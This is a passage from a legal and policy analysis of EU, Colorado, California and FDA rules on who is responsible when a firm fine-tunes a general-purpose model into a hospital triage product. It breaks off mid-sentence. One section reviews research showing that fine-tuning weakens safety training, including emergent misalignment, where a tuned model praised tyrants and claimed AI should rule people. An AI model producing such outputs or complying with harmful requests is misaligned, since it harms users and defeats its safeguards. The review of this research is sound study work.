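If the triage firm rents a model and writes its own software around it, the firm isn't changing the purpose of an existing system, so Article 25(2) does not apply to the model's maker. If the firm instead configures a ready-made assistant to rank patients and sells the result under its own name, it turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. The firm then becomes the provider of the triage product, and Article 25(2) requires the assistant's supplier to cooperate closely with it.

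Since the 2026 amendments, that cooperation has to include, where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough to assess whether the product complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The firm most needs the second item, which Annex XII omits. A customer that rents a bare model can still request it under Article 25(4) by arguing that a provider can't manage faults it doesn't know about. A customer that starts from a finished system doesn't need that argument because it can cite the text directly.

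The supplier of the system can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The Council's 2022 version would have required good faith, but the final Act does not. A supplier that knew hospitals were ignoring its terms might therefore still avoid the duties.

This exclusion applies only to Article 25(2), because it opens with "This paragraph shall not apply". Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) has no comparable rule, and Article 53 has none either. So a maker whose terms forbid medical use must still give its standard documentation to a firm that intends to build on the model. Read literally, Article 25(4) also requires the maker to reach a written agreement with a firm that has built a triage product, because the duty depends on where the model is used, not on what its maker wanted.

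| Source of help | Who owes it | What the firm gets | When it applies | If the supplier rules out high-risk use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | Maker of a general-purpose model | Standard documentation | Now for newer models, August 2027 for older ones | Still owed |
| Article 25(4) | Supplier of a model, system or other part | Help the firm needs to comply, set out in writing | December 2027 or August 2028 | Still owed on a literal reading |
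| Article 25(2) | Original provider of a system that the firm makes high-risk | Documentation, known faults and technical access | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not owed |

Under the literal reading, a supplier that escaped Article 25(2) by ruling out high-risk use could still owe much the same help under Article 25(4), which covers AI systems as well as models. The supplier would also lose the protection of Article 25(2)'s first sentence, which releases the original supplier from being the provider. It would then remain a provider alongside the firm that broke its ban on high-risk use. The legislators can't have wanted that, and the exclusion goes on to mention only cooperation and documentation, so courts will probably limit it to those duties.

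Schnurr proposes letting suppliers rule out high-risk use under Article 25(4) too. Suppliers would lose that protection if they both had a contract concerning the high-risk product and showed, by their conduct or through the circumstances, that they knew of the use and had accepted it. Schnurr argues that duties written for high-risk products would otherwise spread through the whole digital economy. For example, an AI agent might consult a search engine whose owner doesn't know that a hospital is involved. A written agreement isn't possible with a company that the agent contacts only while it is running.

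This is persuasive for the search engine but less so for the maker of the model that ranks the patients. A maker that hosts its model can ask each customer what it is building. If a line in the standard terms were enough, most makers would probably add one. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the text, because the legislators rewrote parts of both paragraphs in 2026 and kept the exclusion in only one.

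A ban may work in practice whatever its legal effect, because the maker can close the account of a customer that breaks its terms. For a triage firm, losing the model would be a more urgent problem than the missing agreement.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce model makers' duties, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission had signalled that enforcement would start gently, calling technical discussions about compliance its "first tool of choice". The Office had already been holding these discussions for a year.

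The Commission followed with its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said some makers had received no request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them.

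The reported subjects did not include the documentation that makers owe their customers. Starting with the most dangerous models makes sense, but early priorities can set expectations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the powers took effect, argued that the Office's choices in the first months would influence how seriously makers took the code of practice. Makers might likewise take Annex XII less seriously if nobody ever asked to see their documents.

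National authorities will supervise the triage product itself. The AI Office supervises some systems made by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, but not medical devices. If a national authority can't complete an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The firm can also complain to the Office about the model's maker, though it might hesitate to report a supplier it can't replace.

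In December 2025 the European Commission said it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, as MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them alongside separate guidelines on substantial modification. Neither set appears to have come out, with less than four weeks of 2026 left.

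*How to Allocate Responsibility Along the AI Value Chain*, a 2026 policy brief, says companies most need answers about when a change to an AI system creates new legal duties and how the companies that develop, supply, adapt and use the system should share responsibility.

The bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The rest were still in development. A firm that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Until a standard covers accuracy, a firm making a triage product has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means.

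Schnurr wants the guidelines to list the information that suppliers should normally provide for each duty, with worked examples from real supply chains, while leaving companies free to comply in other ways. If the AI Office published its voluntary contract terms, a small firm could at least ask a model maker that declined them why the maker's own terms offered less.

### Colorado's developers and deployers

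Colorado divided the duties differently in Senate Bill 24-205, a 2024 law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, including health care decisions. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it. This comparison uses the text passed in 2024, which may differ from what companies in Colorado must follow today.

Under that text, a developer was anyone who built an AI system or intentionally and substantially modified one, and a deployer was a business that used a high-risk system. The triage firm would have been a developer and the hospital a deployer. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and give deployers documentation that included the system's known limitations and how they had evaluated it. A developer that discovered its system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the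 state's attorney general and the deployers it knew about.

Colorado's law would have required more of the hospital than the EU Act's conformity assessment, which is the firm's job. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year, using the developer's documents. This gave part of the assessment to the organisation that knows the patients, although deployers with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt.

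But these duties concerned discrimination, not safety in general, so a triage product that missed meningitis equally often in every patient group would not have breached them. The text also gave the firm less help in getting documents from its own supplier. Developers owed documents to other developers of the same high-risk system, but a general-purpose model might not have counted as one before the firm adapted it.

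## When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The triage firm will have duties under the EU AI Act as the provider of a high-risk system. If it fine-tunes the model inside that system, it may also become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Act's recitals, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning it takes. In July 2025 the Commission issued a rule based on the amount of computation used for fine-tuning.

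### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Most companies would find that hard to judge, so the Commission added an "indicative criterion", which is whether the company's own training used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

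A modifier may not know how much computation the original took. If it can't reasonably find out or make an estimate, a fallback figure applies:

- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The 10^23 figure is the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model. Most models in each group took more computation than that group's minimum, so the fallback will usually be lower than a third of the true figure. If a maker keeps its figure secret, its customers can therefore become providers with less fine-tuning.

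The Commission's consultation draft was stricter. According to Hacker and Holweg, it set the minimum for a general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP. It would also have counted a modifier as a provider if its training, added to the original training, first took a model past 10^25 FLOP. The July text raised the minimum tenfold, and its section on modifiers omits the second test. That section also leaves open whether repeated changes are counted together. If four companies in turn each added a tenth of the original computation, the additions would total 40%, but perhaps none of the four would be a provider.

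The guidelines were formally a draft awaiting translation when they came out (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). The Commission has since issued them in all 24 official languages, still dated 18 July 2025, on its page *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It doesn't appear to have revised the one-third rule. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

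### What a new model provider has to do

For most models, the new provider's duties cover only its own changes. It must document what it changed and which training data it added, for the authorities and for companies that build on the modified model. This documentation must include test results. The provider must also have a copyright policy for the added data and publish a summary of it. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Open models are exempt from some of these duties. None of the duties sets a safety standard for the modified model.

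The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the European Commission presumes that the modified version has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission justifies this by saying that the original maker can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

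It isn't always obvious who modified the model. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the triage firm used the maker's own fine-tuning service, the maker would still hold the weights, so the firm might not count as the modifier.

### How far the triage firm is from the line

The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each parameter takes about six operations per token, two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

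Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the triage firm fine-tunes it with three passes over 50,000 old notes of 400 tokens each, the model trains on 60 million more tokens.

| Training | Computation (FLOP) | Compared with the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 times as much |
| One-third line | 1.27 × 10^25 | |
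| Fallback line, if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | About a quarter |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | About 5,000 times less |
| Fine-tuning on the firm's notes | 1.5 × 10^20 | About 87,000 times less |

Choosing a smaller model would not bring the firm closer to the threshold. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so it cancels out of the comparison, and a modifier reaches the threshold only by training on a third as much text as the maker did. For this model that is about 5.2 trillion tokens, or 13 billion triage notes. A hospital with 60,000 emergency visits a year would need more than 200,000 years to write that many. Techniques that adjust only some of the parameters use even less computation, and a firm that adapts a model with instructions or documents does no training.

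### Safeguards that harmless training can weaken

Experiments since 2023 have shown that fine-tuning on this scale can substantially change a model's behaviour, even though it uses relatively little computation.

Qi and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known early result with two models that are now long obsolete, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts that both models gave more harmful responses on average after this training, even though the data was harmless.

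*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) attributes the effect to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier while it learns something new. Safety training seems especially easy to disturb because it often affects little more than the opening words of an answer.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same problem in Llama 2 and Mistral models, which complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning, whether they were trained on school maths problems, a standard set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, or computer code. The paper treats this as forgetting and tries to limit it with methods adapted from continual learning, a field that tries to teach models new tasks without erasing old ones. A specialiser may therefore be able to reduce the loss, provided it knows that the loss has occurred.

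### Models adapted for medicine and law

Experiments on medical models are closer to the triage firm's situation. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) used ten categories of high-risk medical questions to compare Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with versions that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine. The original model responded unsafely 1.6% of the time, and a medical version called UltraMedical did so 61.2% of the time. UltraMedical's harmful answers were also more specific and more useful to someone who wanted to act on them. But another medical version responded unsafely only 4.8% of the time, so medical data does not destroy the safeguards by itself, and the training method also matters.

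A larger model doesn't necessarily lose less safety when it is fine-tuned. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in three-turn Japanese conversations about medical ethics and compared two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with medical versions built on them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found more mixed results. Medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, while UltraMedical consistently became safer, even though it had done so badly on the medical questions in the other paper. The two papers may have used different versions of UltraMedical, but they also tested different things. One tested models' answers to medical questions, and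 the other tested how they controlled a robot that looks after patients. A specialiser that relied on a good score from one of these tests could be badly wrong about how its model would do on the other.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found smaller effects. The study adapted three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to health care, law and finance, using either clean or deliberately misleading training data and four training methods. It repeated each combination three times, for 216 runs in all, then measured how well the models avoided common false beliefs and how many of 200 harmful requests they failed to refuse.

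Ordinary fine-tuning raised the failure rate of the two models that already had safety training by only about 3 percentage points on average. The largest increase was about 10 points, for Google's Gemma-2 2B after training on health care. Gemma's score on the truthfulness test (scored from 0 to 1) also fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after training on health care and finance, while Llama 3.2 1B's score rose by about 0.02 after training on law and finance. The misleading data did not consistently make results worse.

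More worryingly, none of the three methods tried for preserving the safeguards made the safety-trained models less likely to comply with harmful requests. Mixing examples of good behaviour into the training data raised the failure rate by almost 10 points on average and by as much as 45 in individual cases. A firm that took this precaution without testing the result could end up with a less safe model than if it had taken no precaution.

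The amounts of training were tiny. The health care runs used at most about 15 million tokens. TinyLlama, one of the three models, was originally trained on three trillion, about 200,000 times as many. By the six-operations formula, that training took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so TinyLlama would not normally count as a general-purpose model under the guidelines. A company could therefore retrain it by any amount without reaching the one-third rule, unless the retraining itself produced a general-purpose model.

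Paramkusham also found an error in the scoring. The software recognised refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", written with a straight apostrophe. Llama 3.2 1B often used a curly one, so the software counted those refusals as compliance and inflated the model's failure rate several times over. Paramkusham also cites work by Fraser and colleagues in which the safety scores of fine-tuned models varied substantially after apparently trivial changes to the training setup. A twelve-person firm relying on a single test could easily conclude that its model is safer or less safe than it is.

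### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that aren't in the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In some, it praised tyrants or claimed that AI should rule over people. The original model gave no such answers.

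The team also trained a model on the same flawed code, but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not misbehave in this way. So the misbehavior probably depends on what the examples imply about the character of whoever wrote the code, not just on the flawed code itself.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced a similar effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's normal behaviour. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a firm that tests only its triage rankings might not.

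A hospital's old notes differ from this data because they contain honest mistakes scattered among mostly sound decisions. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect the triage product to become hostile. Most of the other studies measured whether models refuse harmful requests, which emergency nurses seldom make. The drop in truthfulness is closer to what could hurt a patient, although the test for it contains no triage cases. None of the studies measured how fine-tuning affects the ranking of patients. They are relevant to the one-third rule mainly because they undermine the assumption that a small amount of training makes only a small difference.

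### Why the Commission chose a bright line

The Commission knew that computation was an imperfect measure. Its main argument for using it was certainty, since a company can usually estimate its computation with a short calculation and immediately know whether it counts as a provider. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes legal certainty as the aim of the guidelines as a whole.

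Another aim was to spare small companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. Few modifications meet the threshold today, but the Commission expects more to do so as companies use more computation to modify models. If every fine-tuning run counted, the thousands of organisations that adapt models through Microsoft's service alone could all become providers that the AI Office would have to supervise.

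Evidence of harm from modified models was also thin when the Commission wrote the rule. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found that verifiable real-world cases were "surprisingly scarce". They added that it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, so the scarcity is only weak evidence of safety.

The rule gives a sensible result for the triage firm. A copyright policy and a summary of training data would not protect a baby whom the product ranks too low, and the firm will have to test its product anyway under the rules for high-risk systems. A stricter rule might have required the firm's twelve people to assess dangers to the whole EU if they had fine-tuned a model with systemic risk, even just to teach it some hospital abbreviations.

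The gap is more serious for products outside the high-risk list. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hateful posts and releases it as a chatbot. The maker didn't do the fine-tuning, the organisation stays below the one-third threshold, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system. Nobody would then have to assess the new model's systemic risks.

The experiments also suggest that a model's original maker can't foresee the effects of even smaller modifications. This is a problem for the Commission's reasoning, which puts duties on companies that make large modifications because the original maker can't foresee what those will do, and so implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's own research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues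 (2025) said they knew of no technique for reliably bounding in advance how much fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

### California's compute and cost lines

California's legislature passed a different rule in 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned one of these models would have been responsible for the result as its developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer's duties would have extended to the fine-tuned copies.

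The EU's threshold rises with the amount of computation used to train the original model, whereas California's did not. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the EU's threshold is 3.3 × 10^25, close to California's. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, it is 1.7 × 10^26, more than five times California's.

The $10 million cost threshold would have been easy for a small firm to understand. The triage firm, which had €300,000, would have known it had not spent $10 million on fine-tuning. But a cost threshold becomes less useful as computing gets cheaper, because the same dangerous change may cost $12 million one year and $4 million a few years later.

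California's rule had one clear advantage over the EU's, because small modifications did not leave a model without a responsible developer. The maker also had to take reasonable care over fine-tuned copies, which gave it a reason to find out how well its safeguards worked after fine-tuning. This duty covered only critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so it would not have helped a patient in a hospital queue. In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that the bill did not take into account whether an AI system operated in a high-risk setting.

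### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could also test how much a model's behaviour has changed, regardless of how much training caused the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

In the first method, testers score the original and the modified model on several broad abilities and add up the sizes of the changes. If the scores on four abilities go from 5, 4, 4 and 3 to 5, 4.5, 4 and 2.8, the total change is 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.7. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the total passed some limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this method because a general-purpose model is defined by its broad abilities. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and hence its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, and suggest adding a profile of tendencies in future work.

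The second method compares the two models' answers question by question and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the triage firm gives both models 1,000 pairs of patients and asks which patient in each pair is more urgent. Each model gets 900 right, so their accuracy is the same. But the original's 100 errors are spread across all kinds of patients, while the tuned model's 100 errors all involve babies, and the two models never get the same pair wrong.

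The models then agree on 800 pairs, or 80%. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82%, because both would be right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The corrected score is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The firm would therefore know that it had a very different model even though the accuracy had not changed.

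This method is much better for triage because it can detect a narrow change in the area that matters. It is less suitable as a general legal test because the result depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. Both methods also need a cut-off, which the study leaves to policymakers. A company would have to finish testing before it knew whether it was a provider, whereas applying the one-third rule takes a few minutes.

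### Three questions for the company that modifies a model

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on makers, who would have to consider how customers might modify their models. If that proved insufficient, regulators could use three questions to pick out the modifiers that need duties of their own:

1. Do the regulations already cover the original model?
2. Has the modifier knowingly or intentionally altered its safeguards in a significant way?
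3. Does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

A company that modifies a model that the regulations don't cover has no new duties. If the regulations do cover the model and the answer to either of the other two questions is yes, the company would have to register with an authority. It would also have to show either that its change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk, for instance by restricting where people can use the model. Reasons to answer yes to the third question could include a warning from the maker, a large amount of computation, or a model that has become significantly more capable at tasks used in high-risk domains.

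This test would catch the company with the hateful chatbot more reliably than the one-third rule does. Its results for the triage firm are less predictable. If the firm has loosened a filter on violent content to suit emergency notes, a strict regulator might call that a significant change to a safeguard. The firm also fine-tuned the model to make it better at emergency medicine, and if that is a high-risk domain, success alone could be a reason for the firm to register. Williams and colleagues seem to have graver dangers in mind, such as help with biological weapons, and a regulator would need to define the domains accordingly.

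If the firm had to register, it could meet the second duty fairly easily by showing that only one hospital's staff can access the model. That would address a concern about misuse, but it wouldn't show that the model ranks babies correctly.

The three-question test is weakest on accidental damage, the subject of most of the experiments. A firm that weakens a safeguard by accident has not knowingly altered it, and if it doesn't check its model, it may have no reason to believe anything is wrong. It would then have no duties, while a more careful firm that checked its model and found a fault would have to register. A warning from the maker would help, because the firm could no longer claim ignorance. A short compulsory check after every fine-tuning run would also help, and the three questions would then be used only to decide who must do more.

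### Compute plus a scan of the consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third line but add what they call consequence scanning. A company below the line would have to think through, with technical advice, what its modification might lead to. If it found a major risk, it would become a provider despite being below the line. They accept a line as high as one third only with such a scan.

The scan borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to rank the ways a product can fail. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. Suppose, as before, that the triage firm has fine-tuned its model only on adults' notes. Misranking a sick baby might score 10 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, for an overall score of 280. Occasionally printing a patient's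 age in the wrong column might score 3, 5 and 2, for an overall score of 30.

The firm would be right to deal with the problem involving babies first, either by adding children's notes to the training data or by keeping children out of the product. But the method has a known weakness, which is that multiplying the scores can rank a rare disaster too low. A failure that scored 10 for severity but only 1 and 2 on the other two scales would score 20 overall and rank below the misplaced age.

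The scan also covers changes that involve no training, such as instructions to the model and connected documents. Hacker and Holweg think these will seldom make a company a model provider, but they would make exceptions for, say, a prompt that tells a model to produce hate speech. If a system gives factory workers outdated maintenance instructions, they conclude that the fault lies in the system, not the model, so liability law and the rules for high-risk systems should deal with it.

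The same reasoning seems to fit the triage firm. A scan would certainly reveal a major risk, since a patient could die, and under the combined test the firm might then become a model provider. But the firm already has to manage that risk as the provider of a high-risk system, so making it a model provider too would mostly add paperwork. The paper's maintenance example suggests a sensible limit on its own test, which is to let the scan create model duties only where no other rules cover the danger.

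Their proposal for sharing the work between companies, called federated compliance, would help the firm more. The maker would test the original model with standard benchmarks and publish the results and the known risks. The specialiser would test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it, with measures suited to that setting. Both would record their results, and a public database would list models and their modifications. Small companies would get simpler procedures but would remain liable for harm.

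In the triage case, the maker would test for faults such as invented vital signs, and the firm would compare the tuned model with the original on the hospital's old notes. The firm could then correct any damage from its training before a nurse saw the product, even though that training used only 1/87,000 of the computation set as the EU's threshold.

The division works only if the firm can still use the original model. Hacker and Holweg treat this access as necessary for tracing a fault to the maker or the firm. The maker also has a reason to keep a copy, since showing that the original doesn't have the fault would help to clear the maker. A firm that downloaded the weights can keep its own copy. A firm that rents its model would need a contract that guarantees access to the original for as long as the tuned version remains in use.

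## Medical devices and the terms on which models are sold

Under US medical device law, whoever sells a finished device is responsible to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for all of it, including the parts it bought. This holds however much the seller changed the general-purpose model inside the product. The FDA's quality rules don't apply to companies that make only components. If the invented triage firm sold its product to an American hospital, its twelve employees would have to do nearly all the regulatory work, and the model's maker would have almost no duties to the FDA.

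FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, a paper for its advisory committee's November 2024 meeting, explains that general-purpose models usually aren't medical devices because they aren't intended for that use, but that some of the products other companies make by adapting them are medical devices.

The triage product would probably be one of those. US law exempts some software that supports a health professional's judgment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA considers, among other things, whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A nurse who sees only a patient's place in the queue can't review the basis for that ranking.

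### What the device maker has to assess

The FDA has had guidance on off-the-shelf software since 1999 and last revised it in 2023. The guidance covers generally available software whose development the device maker doesn't fully control. The device maker should identify the exact version, explain why it suits the device, test it, and work out what could happen to a patient if it fails. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA also expects evidence that the supplier developed the software properly, preferably from an audit. If an audit is impossible and the serious risk remains, the software may not be suitable for the device.

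That standard is hard to meet with a language model. An error in ranking patients can be fatal, and a large model maker is unlikely to let a twelve-person firm audit its training.

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how its approach should change. The paper is not guidance and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers, but it keeps the main division of work. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the device maker would have to test the final device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone".

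The amount of testing would depend on how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. A triage product's errors could have serious consequences, and the product would direct action to a fairly high degree, since staff would largely follow the queue when deciding whom to see next. The FDA would look for patients ranked too high as well as too low, because ranking too many patients as urgent also does harm.

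Testing would start with benchmarks that check, for example, whether the product recognises an emergency, flags uncertainty, and gives the same answer when someone rewords the note. The triage firm would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, such as a "shadow deployment", in which the product ranks real arrivals while staff work without seeing its rankings. This would show how the product performs on hurried notes, but not how many bad rankings nurses would catch.

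In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that the paper doesn't explain how companies should set the design requirements that determine the pass marks. The exposure scenario for the triage model had the same gap, because nobody had agreed on a safe limit.

Doctors and hospitals mostly want the companies to do this work. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups had asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these devices' safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that members of the 2024 advisory panel had debated whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable. But this debate is mainly about how to divide responsibility between the triage firm and the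 hospital, and it doesn't settle how much the firm can expect from the model's maker.

### Devices that already contain a language model

UpDoc, an American company, sells prescription software that helps adults manage their insulin. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the FDA's database lists the software as cleared on 23 December 2025. UpDoc describes it as the first medical software cleared with large language models that talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

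The government seems to disagree. After the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

The product's design may explain the difference. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes one part of the software that converses with patients and logs their blood glucose, meals and symptoms, and a separate part that carries out dosing instructions defined by a physician. In its 2024 paper, the FDA reserved the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, so an official who regarded dosing as UpDoc's real function might not count UpDoc as one.

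The triage firm could copy this design. The model would read the nurse's note and fill in a form with the patient's age, temperature and symptoms, and fixed rules approved by doctors would turn the form into a ranking. Inspectors could check the rules line by line, and replacing the model wouldn't change them. However, if the model entered a healthy oxygen reading that wasn't in the note, correctly applied rules would still rank the patient too low.

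Other devices are less useful as precedents. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists two Aidoc products, cleared in early 2026, that use a "foundation model-based" system to triage CT scans. Aidoc develops the model itself rather than getting it from an outside supplier. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review, to several generative tools, including ones that draft radiology reports. None of these tools has been authorised yet.

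### When the maker changes the model after testing

A device company normally decides when its product changes. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company has to apply to the FDA again. This arrangement works badly when a model maker can replace or withdraw the product's most important component.

The FDA's main tool for avoiding repeated applications is the predetermined change control plan. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how companies can use one for AI. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes the intended changes and the tests each must pass, and includes an impact assessment. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that it must follow the plan exactly.

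RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that researchers found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%.

The triage firm can easily write a plan for changes it controls, such as adding 10,000 local notes to its fine-tuning data. Planning for the maker's next model is much harder, because the firm can predict that there will be one but not what it will do differently. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points to this tension between plans that specify changes in advance and systems whose changes nobody can fully specify.

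The firm could try to specify how it would test a new model instead of specifying the change itself. It might promise to run the old and new models on the same records and switch only if the number of dangerous errors did not rise overall, among babies, or among patients with short notes. That seems a sensible use of the idea, but it is unclear whether the FDA would accept such an open-ended plan. The agency is considering options from a note in the company's own quality records to approval before each change.

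Without a plan, the firm could run out of time, even with the six months' notice that OpenAI promises for generally available models. Suppose the firm needs 60 days to test the replacement and 30 to prepare an application. The FDA aims to decide an ordinary application in 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. That adds up to 180 days, so one round of questions could leave the hospital without the product. With a specialised model, for which OpenAI promises only three months' notice, the firm would probably have to switch the product off.

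A model might also change without notice. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, suggests running a standard test every night to catch this. The device maker would need to design the test carefully. Suppose it uses 500 cases, 25 of them babies, and the model normally gets about 10 (2%) wrong. The device maker sets an alarm at 20 errors. If an update raises the error rate for babies from 2% to 20%, their expected errors rise from 0.5 to 5 and the total rises from 10 to 14.5. The alarm would probably not go off, even though the error rate for babies had risen tenfold. A separate alarm for babies would be much more likely to catch the change.

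Innolitics also wants the FDA to accept less evidence before a device goes on sale in return for this kind of monitoring, and the FDA has asked for views on that exchange. The proposal has some merit, because a study done before launch covers only one version of the model. But Innolitics is a consultancy that sells the services such a system would require, and monitoring catches some errors only after they have reached patients. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

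A firm that downloads a model's weights avoids the problem because it can keep the tested version indefinitely. It must then either find and correct the model's faults without the maker's updates or test each update before installing it.

### Giving the FDA what the device maker can't see

The FDA may want to know how a supplier trained a model, while the supplier regards this as a trade secret. The American College of Radiology asked the FDA's advisory committee for mandatory documentation of the origins and training data of general-purpose models. The FDA's discussion paper proposes a milder approach based on the device master file.

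A device master file is confidential information that a supplier sends directly to the FDA. When a customer applies to sell a device, the supplier lets the FDA consult the file without having to show it to the customer. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to drug regulation, where a company that makes gel capsules can tell the FDA how it makes them without telling the drug company.

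The procedure is not new for software. The FDA's off-the-shelf guidance already suggested it for suppliers that wouldn't share their development records, and Innolitics recalls that FDA staff proposed it for a general-purpose model in 2024. The discussion paper lists what such a file might contain:

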